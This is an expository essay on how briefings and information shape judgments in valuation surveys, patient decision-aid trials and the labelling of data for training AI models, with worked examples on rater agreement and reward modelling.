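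The other position is that a good can have value to people who don't know about it. For example, people who have never heard of a reef can still lose something when a trawler destroys it, if they would have eaten its fish. If a survey told them nothing about the reef, their answers would mostly reflect how well known it was. LaRiviere and colleagues add that governments often use these surveys to design a ballot measure, and voters are likely to learn something about it before they vote. In that case, respondents should know about as much as voters will on election day, which is more than the public knows now but probably less than a long briefing would teach.

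The field's main recent guidance, published by Robert Johnston and colleagues in 2017, leans towards informing respondents. As Needham and colleagues quote it, a questionnaire should clearly present the current conditions, the change to be valued and how it would come about, and should collect evidence that respondents understand, accept and believe this information. Background information should also be neutral, accurate according to experts, and relevant to respondents. Needham and colleagues note that this leaves open how much information is enough.

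A statistical model could in principle adjust the answers afterwards. Cameron and Englin (1997), in *Respondent experience and contingent valuation of environmental goods*, found that values jumped as people's experience of a good rose from zero, and used their model to simulate values at other levels of experience. This method resembles the simulations of a fully informed public and has the same weakness, since people with more experience of a good may have sought it out because they already cared about it.

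Ajzen and colleagues recommend asking for values under more than one description, which relies less on a model. A researcher could give a random half of the sample only the essentials and the other half a full briefing, then report both averages. Suppose the averages are £20 and £45 per household a year, in a region of two million households, and the programme costs £60 million a year. The programme is then worth £40 million a year using the first average and £90 million using the second, so it passes a cost-benefit test only on the second. The government has to judge which group's values should decide the matter, and it can't settle that by running another survey.

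## Patient decision aids in randomized trials

Researchers have run more than 200 randomized trials of patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos or websites that set out the options, outcomes and probabilities before a medical choice and help patients weigh them. Patients who choose an operation will usually have it, whereas respondents in a valuation survey seldom have to pay the amount they name.

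Researchers who test patient decision aids define success differently from those who study opinions. A decision aid can succeed even if a patient makes the same choice she would have made without it, provided that she understands the choice and it suits her. In opinion studies, telling people a fact about foreign aid seems to have failed if nobody's opinion changes.

### More than a leaflet

A decision aid helps a patient make a specific decision, such as whether to have an arthritic knee replaced this year. It compares the operation with exercise, painkillers and doing nothing, and gives the chances of benefit and harm under each, preferably as counts of people out of a hundred. The patient then considers how much she cares about each outcome, for example by rating the importance of walking without pain and of avoiding a long recovery. A leaflet about knee arthritis, by contrast, might just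 explain what causes the pain and how surgeons replace a knee.

Decision aids are meant for choices with no single best answer, which are common in medicine. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) cites a classification of 3,000 treatments in which only 11 percent were clearly beneficial and half had too little evidence to judge. In the 105 trials it reviewed, about 90 percent of the aids gave probabilities, but only 57 percent had an explicit exercise for clarifying values. The others described the outcomes and left patients to work out how they felt about them. About 41 percent of all the aids included other people's experiences.

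By 2003 hundreds of decision aids existed or were in development, and patients had no easy way to tell which were reliable, according to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*. The collaboration (IPDAS) drew up quality criteria. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* describes a version with 44 criteria. Six determine whether something counts as a decision aid, ten guard against harmful bias, and 28 concern quality more generally. The standards cover topics such as balanced information, conflicts of interest and the use of scientific evidence (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*).

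### What patients learn

Cochrane's latest review of these trials, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), is again by Dawn Stacey and colleagues. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The comparison groups received usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of medical guidelines, material on another subject, or nothing.

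| Outcome | Difference from usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values (0 to 100) | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
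| Informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret (0 to 100) | 1.2 points lower, not significant | 22 | High |

The two rows about feeling uninformed and unclear come from a decisional conflict scale, which measures how unsure people are about a choice and why.

Decision aids increase knowledge substantially, but many people who use them remain misinformed. In the 2017 version, Stacey and colleagues reported an average knowledge score of 57 out of 100 with usual care and 70 with an aid. An accurate idea of the risks was held by 27 percent of people with usual care and 57 percent of those who used an aid. More than four in ten aid users therefore still misjudged the risks soon after reading or watching material that explained them. The knowledge tests also covered material from the aid, so part of the gain is short-term memory of its contents.

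Decision aids take up little of doctors' time. Consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used the aid together. When patients used it beforehand, consultations were three minutes shorter on average, but the 2024 review's data were also consistent with no change.

### Which choices change

Early reviews suggested that informed patients choose less surgery. In the 2014 version of the Cochrane review, people who used a decision aid were 0.79 times as likely to choose major elective surgery as people who received usual care. In the 2017 version the ratio was 0.86, and the reduction was statistically significant only if the researchers left out a trial on preventive mastectomy, in which the aid more than doubled the number of operations. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42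 trials and found a ratio of 0.97, with a 95 percent interval from 0.90 to 1.04. The reviews included different trials, so the smaller effect in later reviews doesn't prove that the early estimates were wrong, but it now looks doubtful that aids generally reduce surgery.

In the table, the results for operations come from Cheng and colleagues, and those for other choices come from the 2017 Cochrane review. A ratio below 1 means fewer people chose the procedure after using an aid.

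| Choice | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-back surgery | 2 | 0.70 (0.49 to 1.01) |
| Permanent mechanical heart pump | 2 | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.15) |
| Caesarean section | 4 | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.14) |
| Knee or hip replacement | 6 | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.15) |
| Preventive removal of breasts or ovaries, or hysterectomy | 5 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.24) |
| Blood test for prostate cancer | 10 | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.98) |
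| Prenatal screening | 2 | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.09) |
| Colon cancer screening | 10 | 1.12 (0.95 to 1.31) |
| Starting a new diabetes drug | 4 | 1.65 (1.06 to 2.56) |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the operation, but the differences between operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The result for prostate screening is also fragile, since *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and found no significant link between using an aid and deciding to have the test. Aids also did not significantly change the uptake of breast screening in *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which combined estimates from earlier reviews.

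Some individual trials had much larger effects. Among people who came to an emergency department with chest pain, 58 percent of those who used an aid had a cardiac stress test, compared with 77 percent of those who received usual care. In another trial, 63 percent of people with an aid wanted some effective way to reduce their risk of heart disease, compared with 42 percent without. Aids made no detectable difference to choices about blood-pressure drugs, osteoporosis treatment or chemotherapy for breast cancer.

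### Why the direction varies

Information should reduce demand for a treatment if patients had overestimated its benefits or underestimated its harms, and increase demand if they had made the opposite mistake. Suppose each patient would accept a treatment if it raised her chance of a good recovery by some minimum amount, and these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percentage points. If patients think an operation adds 30 points, 60 percent of them accept it. If they learn that it adds only 20, acceptance falls to 40 percent. If they think a drug adds 10 points and learn that it adds 20, acceptance rises from 20 percent to 40. In both cases, patients' choices change even though the minimum benefit each patient requires stays the same.

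A trial of a decision aid about genetic testing for breast cancer fits this account. Women at higher risk became more interested in the test, while women at average risk became less interested. Averaging across all the women could have hidden both changes.

But that trial found no effect on how the women perceived their risk, which is what should have changed their intentions. In a trial on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, an aid also did not increase the share of patients whose treatment suited their risk. The explanation is sensible, but testing it requires trials that record patients' beliefs about benefits and harms before they see the aid, as economists do when they measure learning rates.

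Aids may also change choices by reducing pressure from the doctor. In a small trial on the same heart condition, 15 of 16 patients started the blood thinner warfarin when practice recommendations guided their care, compared with 4 of 16 patients given a decision aid. Patients in the first group may have overestimated the drug's benefits, or may just have followed the guideline.

### One trial of weight-loss surgery

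A 2011 trial by David Arterburn and colleagues shows how these studies work. They recruited 152 American adults who were considering weight-loss surgery and had a chronic health problem related to obesity. Their average age was about 50, and 111 were women. The researchers randomly assigned 75 people to watch a video decision aid on their own and 77 to receive a booklet. They measured knowledge, decisional conflict, treatment choice and confidence in making the decision. Only about seven people dropped out, so missing participants are unlikely to explain the results.

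Stacey and colleagues report that the video reduced the choice of surgery by a statistically significant 29 percent. That is close to the smallest reduction a trial of this size can detect. If 60 percent of the booklet group had chosen surgery, a 29 percent reduction would put the video group at about 43 percent, and the margin of error on that 17-point difference would be about 16 points.

The match between people's values and their choices improved faster in the video group, immediately after viewing. But Stacey and colleagues list the trial among those that found no difference between groups in this match. Perhaps people who read only the booklet needed more time to reach a choice that suited them.

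Arterburn and colleagues also retested knowledge later. Cheng and colleagues combined these scores with those from three other surgery trials and found that, after one to six months, people who had used an aid scored only 0.10 standard deviations higher than people who had not, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Across 15 trials, the difference immediately after using an aid was 0.32 standard deviations. Forgetting matters less here than it does for a policy opinion because a patient needs the facts mainly when she decides, although it matters more for a drug that she has to decide to take every morning.

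### Whether the choice matches the patient's values

To judge whether an aid succeeded, researchers need to measure whether each person chose well by her own standards, which a rise or fall in the number choosing surgery doesn't show. Most use the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice. A patient takes a knowledge test, rates her attitude to the option on a scale, and then accepts or declines it. Her choice counts as informed and consistent with her values if she scores above the midpoint on knowledge and acts in line with her attitude. A woman can therefore meet the standard by having screening she favours or by declining screening she opposes.

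Other researchers set the pass mark for knowledge at 60 or 66 percent, ask patients how important particular outcomes are, or use a regression to predict which option a person's values favour. No measure is generally accepted as best. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* rates the certainty of the outcome as only moderate because few trials measure it.

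The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) puts the increase in these choices at 18.6 percentage points. With a ratio of 1.75, that means a rise from about 25 percent of patients to about 43 percent. Much of the rise could come from more patients passing the knowledge test. Suppose 70 percent of people act in line with their attitudes whether or not they use an aid, and the aid raises the share who pass the test from 36 to 63 percent. If passing is unrelated to acting on one's attitude, the share who do both rises from 0.7 × 36 = 25 percent to 0.7 × 63 = 44 percent. The ratio is then 1.75, even though the aid hasn't helped anyone match a choice to their values.

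The trials in the 2017 review give some reason to suspect that decision aids improve patients' knowledge more than the match between their values and their choices. In the ten trials that required both knowledge and a matching choice, people who used an aid were 2.06 times as likely to meet the standard as those who did not. In the six that measured only the match, Stacey and colleagues found no difference between the groups. Knowledge still belongs in the measure, since a man who dreads a stroke and picks a useless drug to prevent one has acted on his values without getting what he wanted. But researchers should report knowledge and the match separately.

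A more basic objection is that the aid may create the values against which the patient's choice is then judged. Suppose 60 of 100 men favour a screening test and 40 oppose it. A one-sided video turns all of them against the test, and all of them decline it. If the researcher asks about attitudes only after the video, every man's choice matches his attitude. If the men also remember enough facts, the video gets a perfect score.

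In one prostate-screening trial in the 2017 review, men who declined the test after using the aid were less concerned about prostate cancer than men who requested it after using the aid. Among men with usual care, those who declined and those who requested the test were about equally concerned. It is hard to tell why the results differed. The aid may have helped men act on a concern they already had, or it may have reassured some men, who then declined. Men may also have decided first and played down their concern afterwards.

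Defenders of decision aids can reply that many patients have no settled values to distort. A man who has never thought about incontinence can't say how he would trade it against a lower risk of dying of cancer. He has to form a view, much as respondents in valuation surveys may have to construct a price. It is better for him to do so knowing what each option involves, which is why the IPDAS standards require balanced information. Aids also raise uptake of some treatments and lower uptake of others, so they don't simply push patients away from medicine.

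That reply justifies changing people's values only if the aid is balanced, and a match between values and choices can't show that it is. Cheng and colleagues found that only 11 of the 58 trials in their review used an aid that met all 16 criteria on a short version of the IPDAS checklist, although every aid compared the options fairly. A researcher could test for undue influence by asking a randomly chosen half of the patients to rate the outcomes, such as pain or incontinence, before they see the aid. If their later choices fit these ratings, the aid probably helped them act on values they already had. If the ratings change, the researcher could test whether aids with different but equally fair wording change them in the same direction.

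### Blinding and follow-up

Patients who watch a special video know they have received something extra, and they may say they feel well informed partly out of politeness, a form of demand effect. In 161 of the 209 trials in the 2024 review, the reports were too vague to show whether participants and staff knew who was in which group. Politeness is unlikely to explain better scores on a knowledge test, and few people would refuse an operation to please a researcher. But some trials recorded only which option patients said they preferred, and the reviews counted that as their choice. Doctors who treat both groups can also blur the comparison, because they may start explaining the options more fully to everyone.

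Trials measure most outcomes within minutes or days of patients using the aid. Longer studies show little sign of lasting differences in how people feel about the decision. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* reports a trial of women who had inherited a high risk of breast cancer. After three months, average decisional conflict was 25.6 out of 100 with an aid and 26.8 without. After a year, the averages were 21.5 with an aid and 21.0 without. In an earlier trial, an aid reduced decisional conflict only among women who had been undecided at the start.

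Regret would be a more natural test of whether people chose well, but researchers measured it only weeks to months after the decision, which is too early for many choices. A man who declines a prostate test at 55 may not learn until he is 70 whether it would have helped him. Regret also depends on luck, since a patient can choose carefully and still be the one in a hundred who gets a serious infection.

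## Briefings, guidelines and context given to people who label data

Unlike patients using a decision aid, people who label data choose on someone else's behalf. If a company pays people to judge social-media posts or chatbot answers, what it should tell them beforehand depends on whether it wants their own opinions or wants them to apply an opinion it already holds.

### Facts, rules and examples

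The rater in the earlier example has to choose between a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug and a clumsy one that gives the right dose. Her employer could tell her the correct dose. This would inform her preference, much as the budget figure informs an opinion on foreign aid, but she would still decide how much accuracy matters compared with clarity.

The employer could also give her a rule, such as always choosing the answer that recommends seeing a doctor. If she follows it, her choice shows her employer's preference rather than her own. Or the employer could show her some pairs with the better answer marked. She then has to guess the rule behind the examples, and may judge answers by a feature the employer never meant her to use, such as length.

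Giving labellers rules is appropriate for some purposes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which encourages raters to use their own judgment, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a single view set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying how people disagree about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social-media company enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Many dataset creators have chosen neither, so their labels neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

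Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
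| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67.4 percent agreement in the group that gave personal opinions. That group's kappa is therefore (73.9 − 67.4)/(100 − 67.4) = 0.20, which is low even though people agreed on 73.9 percent of the labels.

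The short definition did not increase agreement among raters, while the detailed guidelines nearly eliminated disagreement. But raters can apply guidelines faithfully while disagreeing with them, so this result doesn't show that anyone's opinion of the posts changed.

### Facts about the author

For many early datasets of offensive language, raters saw only the text of each post. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that this caused problems for African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary or friendly. A classifier trained on one such dataset flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English more typical of white Americans.

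The researchers then tested whether telling raters about the dialect would help. For each of 1,351 tweets, they collected five judgments from separate sets of raters in three conditions. The first set saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was instructed to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

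Without the extra information, workers said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1 percent with the dialect information and 30.1 percent with the race information. The share of tweets that workers found offensive themselves fell from 26.9 percent to 18.0 percent with the race information, but the smaller drop with the dialect information wasn't statistically significant.

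The dialect is relevant to the question because it is evidence of what the tweet's writer meant. But the ratings could have fallen for reasons other than what the workers learned from it. The instructions emphasized race as well as stating the dialect, and about three-quarters of the workers were white and may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. The stated dialect was also a guess, which a program had made from the words in each tweet.

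Information about an author can also bias judgments of an argument's logic, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of online comments labeled as written by a human or an AI. They rated fallacious comments 0.82 points higher for logic when the comments were labeled as human-written than when they were labeled as AI-written, and 0.96 points higher than in the control group. The label thus worked like a party cue. Language models' judgments of the same comments did not differ significantly between labels.

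### Showing raters the conversation

Some posts are hard to judge without seeing what came before. "Great argument!" is a compliment on its own but probably sarcastic if the previous comment called someone stupid. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups of raters, who judged whether each comment was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people away. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion.

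The group without context marked 11 comments as toxic, and the group with context marked 16. The totals differ by five, but the groups disagreed on 13 comments, of which nine were marked toxic only with context and four only without it.

Some of the 13 changes might have occurred without any context, because only three people judged each comment in each group. Suppose any rater has a 30 percent chance of calling a certain borderline comment toxic. A majority of three will then do so 22 percent of the time, so two groups with the same information will give it different labels 34 percent of the time. A second group without context would have shown how many changes to expect by chance. The split between nine increases and four decreases is also weak evidence that context shifts labels in one direction overall, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if it didn't.

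A larger sample supports the increase. Raters marked 0.6 percent of 10,000 comments as toxic when they judged them without context, and 1.5 percent of another 10,000 when they judged them in context. But *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), a follow-up that used 10,000 comments from a different source, found that people judged fewer posts to be toxic when they could see the previous post. It describes this as consistent with the earlier study, although the earlier study's figures show an increase. The results may differ because the two sources contain different kinds of conversation. The follow-up also compared its new labels with existing ones, so the raters may have differed in more than the information they received.

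*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined why labels change when people see context. In the dataset it started from, seeing earlier tweets changed the label of 12 percent of tweets. The researchers then had one group of people label a subset twice, three months apart, first without and then with up to five earlier tweets. In some cases people needed the context to recognise an insult. In others they seem to have made a mistake on one of the two occasions, sometimes because the surrounding tweets misled them. More context can therefore make labels worse as well as better, for example by making a harmless reply look hostile because it appears in the middle of a quarrel.

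Context also helps only if raters read it. In a trial run, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters more of the conversation and noticed that they tended to ignore all of it. The researchers then showed a single previous comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one being judged, so that raters had to look at both.

### Examples and layout

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets that test language models. People wrote most of the test questions after seeing a few examples. For a test about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long", and so did 88 percent of the finished questions. Across the datasets, on average, 73 percent of the examples shared one obvious pattern, which recurred in about 60 percent of the data.

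To test whether people use "how long" simply because it is the natural way to ask about duration, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without samples. The students used "how long" in 68 percent of their questions when they had samples and in 38 percent when they didn't. For a test about identifying people and things in a text, they used "What is the name" in 32 percent of questions with samples and 8 percent without. Ten students are too few for precise estimates, but the samples seem to have caused much of the repetition.

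Models then learned the pattern. On seven of the datasets, a fairly small model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 55.9 out of 100 on similar questions and 42.2 on the rest. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with scores of 56.4 and 52.4. These people wrote questions rather than judging answers, so it's an inference that raters would similarly copy superficial features of sample judgments. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each person a different random selection from a large, varied pool of examples, which would at least prevent everyone from copying the same feature.

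Even the screen layout can change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five layouts of the same task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000 for hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
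| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of labels marking hate speech differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between screen layouts, although nobody had any extra information. That difference is more than half the effect of telling raters about an author's race. People marked the fewest tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, perhaps because they could tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks.

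They trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. Those trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2 percent, against 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. But classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, so they don't seem to have learned a different standard from each of the five layouts.

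To measure the effect of a briefing, a researcher should therefore keep everything else on the screen the same. The same precaution separates the effects of information from those of framing in opinion surveys.

### What the user wanted

Raters who compare chatbot answers often don't know who asked the question or why. "Is coffee good for you?" needs a different answer if the user has high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 questions from collections that researchers use to compare language models, and kept 1,881 that three models all judged to need more context. Models then wrote follow-up questions, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, and picked plausible answers.

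The researchers compared judges' preferences when nobody saw the context, when only the judges saw it, and when the models that wrote the chatbot answers saw it too. The table shows how often judges preferred each of two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining judgments were ties.

| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | Language-model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
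| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and the models writing the answers | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Showing the context to the human judges but not to the models didn't change which model the judges preferred, in this pair or the study's other two. When the models also saw the context, the human judges' preference reversed in two of the three pairs, but they were then comparing different answers. Language-model judges reversed their preference in all three pairs when only the judges saw the context, although one pair had been almost tied.

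The human result is less certain than it looks because it rests on at most 100 questions for each pair and arrangement, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 10 points. Judgments of individual answers can also change without altering the overall ranking. In a comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, human judges preferred Claude with or without the context, but when they saw the context, Claude's lead fell from 21 points to 9 and the share of ties rose from 4 to 18 percent. The judges may have realised that neither answer suited the user.

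The context also seems to have changed people's reasons. Judges who saw it were 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to explain their choice by style, length or other surface features. But only these judges had to check whether each answer met every condition in the context before choosing between them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that such a checklist can itself change judgments. When raters first checked answers for a list of errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Giving both groups a checklist, with neutral questions for the group without context, would help separate the two effects.

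### Errors that raters miss

Context about the user doesn't help a rater who can't tell whether an answer is true. Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to write in a cautious or an assertive tone, asked paid raters to mark factual errors in the answers, and checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Share in which raters found factual errors | Share in which the researchers found them |
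|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but raters noticed the fewest in them. If both columns applied to the same answers, raters would have missed at least 43 percent of the errors in cautious answers and 91 percent of those in assertive ones. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers checked no more than about 60 answers for each tone and knew what they hoped to find, but the gap between their findings and the raters' is still very large.

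The raters had instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but evidently many didn't, or didn't do it well. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and looking up every claim takes much longer than reading a confident paragraph. An instruction to check the facts helps only if raters follow it, whereas a completed fact-check would give them the facts directly.

Researchers could easily test this by giving a random half of the raters a fact-check, a set of reliable sources or a short briefing on the subject, and comparing which answers the two halves prefer. Experiments like this on people who rate AI answers are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) studies a related question: how judges respond to citations already in the answers. Human judges preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had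 fewer citations in total. The paper suggests giving raters clearer criteria for judging citations and tools for checking them, but doesn't test whether either would improve their choices.

A language model could write the fact-checks cheaply, but raters might believe them too readily. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chenglei Si and others in which people relied too much on a model's explanations when they were convincing but wrong. A model could also mislead raters with true statements if it mentioned the faults of only one answer, just as chatbots can persuade people by supplying facts for one side.

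### From a label to a reward

Suppose a fact-check does change some raters' choices. Rearranging the earlier rule for reward scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the effect on training. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward that fits their choices is

r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

The table shows what happens when a briefing raises p by 5 percentage points.

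| Share preferring A | Difference in reward before | Difference in reward after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 48% to 53% | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 |

If the share of raters who prefer A rises from 60 to 65 percent, A's lead over B becomes about one and a half times as large. A rise from 48 to 53 percent changes the difference by about the same amount, but it also moves A from behind B to ahead of it. Training a language model to earn higher rewards will then push it toward A instead of B. A small effect on raters therefore matters most when they were nearly evenly divided.

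Developers sometimes combine several raters' choices into one majority label, which enlarges the effect of a briefing. If a briefing raises the share of raters who prefer A from 60 to 65 percent, the chance that a majority of three prefers A rises from 64.8 to 71.8 percent. A reward model trained on majority labels would give A a lead of 0.61 before the briefing and 0.94 afterwards, an increase of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for individual labels.

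A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it learns which features raters tend to like. Suppose uninformed raters' choices lead it to add 0.6 for a confident tone and subtract 0.4 for a factual error. A confident wrong answer then scores 0.2 more than a hesitant correct one, and the model predicts that 55 percent of raters will prefer it. If fact-checks help raters notice more errors, the penalty might grow to 0.9. The wrong answer would then score 0.3 less, and the predicted share would fall to 43 percent. The larger penalty helps only if the model can detect errors in new answers. Otherwise it may learn to penalize something that often accompanies errors, such as unusual names or numbers.

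Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that training rewards a confident tone. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), even though different people gave them. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, also sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

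A reward model can give misleading scores when its training data leave out information that the raters had. Suppose a cheerful answer about coffee wins 90 percent of comparisons when raters know the user is healthy, but only 20 percent when they know the user has high blood pressure. The answer's reward should be 2.20 higher than the alternative's for healthy users and 1.39 lower for users with high blood pressure. If the two kinds of user are equally common and the training data omit the user's health, the answer wins 55 percent of comparisons overall, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.20 for everyone, including people with high blood pressure.

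### Agreement after a briefing

Developers often measure label quality by how often raters agree, and agreement usually rises when raters receive the same guidelines or briefing. But raters who agree may all have made the same mistake.

Suppose 60 percent of raters choose the answer with the right dose of a drug. Two raters picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the developer then gives everyone a briefing that states the correct dose and 95 percent choose the right answer, agreement rises to 90.5 percent. Agreement would have risen just as much if the briefing had stated the wrong dose and 95 percent had chosen the wrong answer, but the right answer's score in the reward model would have gone from 0.41 above the wrong answer's to 2.94 below it.

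Raters can also share an error without any briefing. Suppose a quarter of answers contain a factual error, each rater notices 9 percent of these errors, and nobody raises a false alarm. Two raters would agree on about 96 percent of all answers, because they would usually both find nothing wrong. Yet nearly a quarter of the majority labels would be wrong. Kappa would be only about 0.07, which would be some warning of the problem. If a briefing led everyone to overlook the same errors and notice the same others, kappa would be much higher and the problem harder to detect.

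Whether more agreement is desirable depends on what the labels are for. With prescriptive labels, disagreement suggests that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. With descriptive labels, Röttger and colleagues point out, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, so agreement can't measure the quality of the data. An increase in agreement after a briefing is useful if the briefing cleared up a misunderstanding, but not if it made people reluctant to express an unusual view.

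Information can also change labels without making people agree more. In the Wikipedia study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, context raised the share of toxic labels, but a measure of agreement similar to kappa was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 9 percentage points with context, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Agreement also remained low, at 71 to 76 percent. This figure is the average share of three judges who chose the most popular option, and it would be 75 percent if they chose between two answers by tossing coins.

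To find out whether a briefing made raters more accurate, a developer needs some items whose correct labels come from someone who didn't write the briefing. Matters of opinion have no correct labels, but two people with different views could each write a briefing for a random half of the raters. If raters agree within each half but not between the halves, they are probably repeating their briefing.
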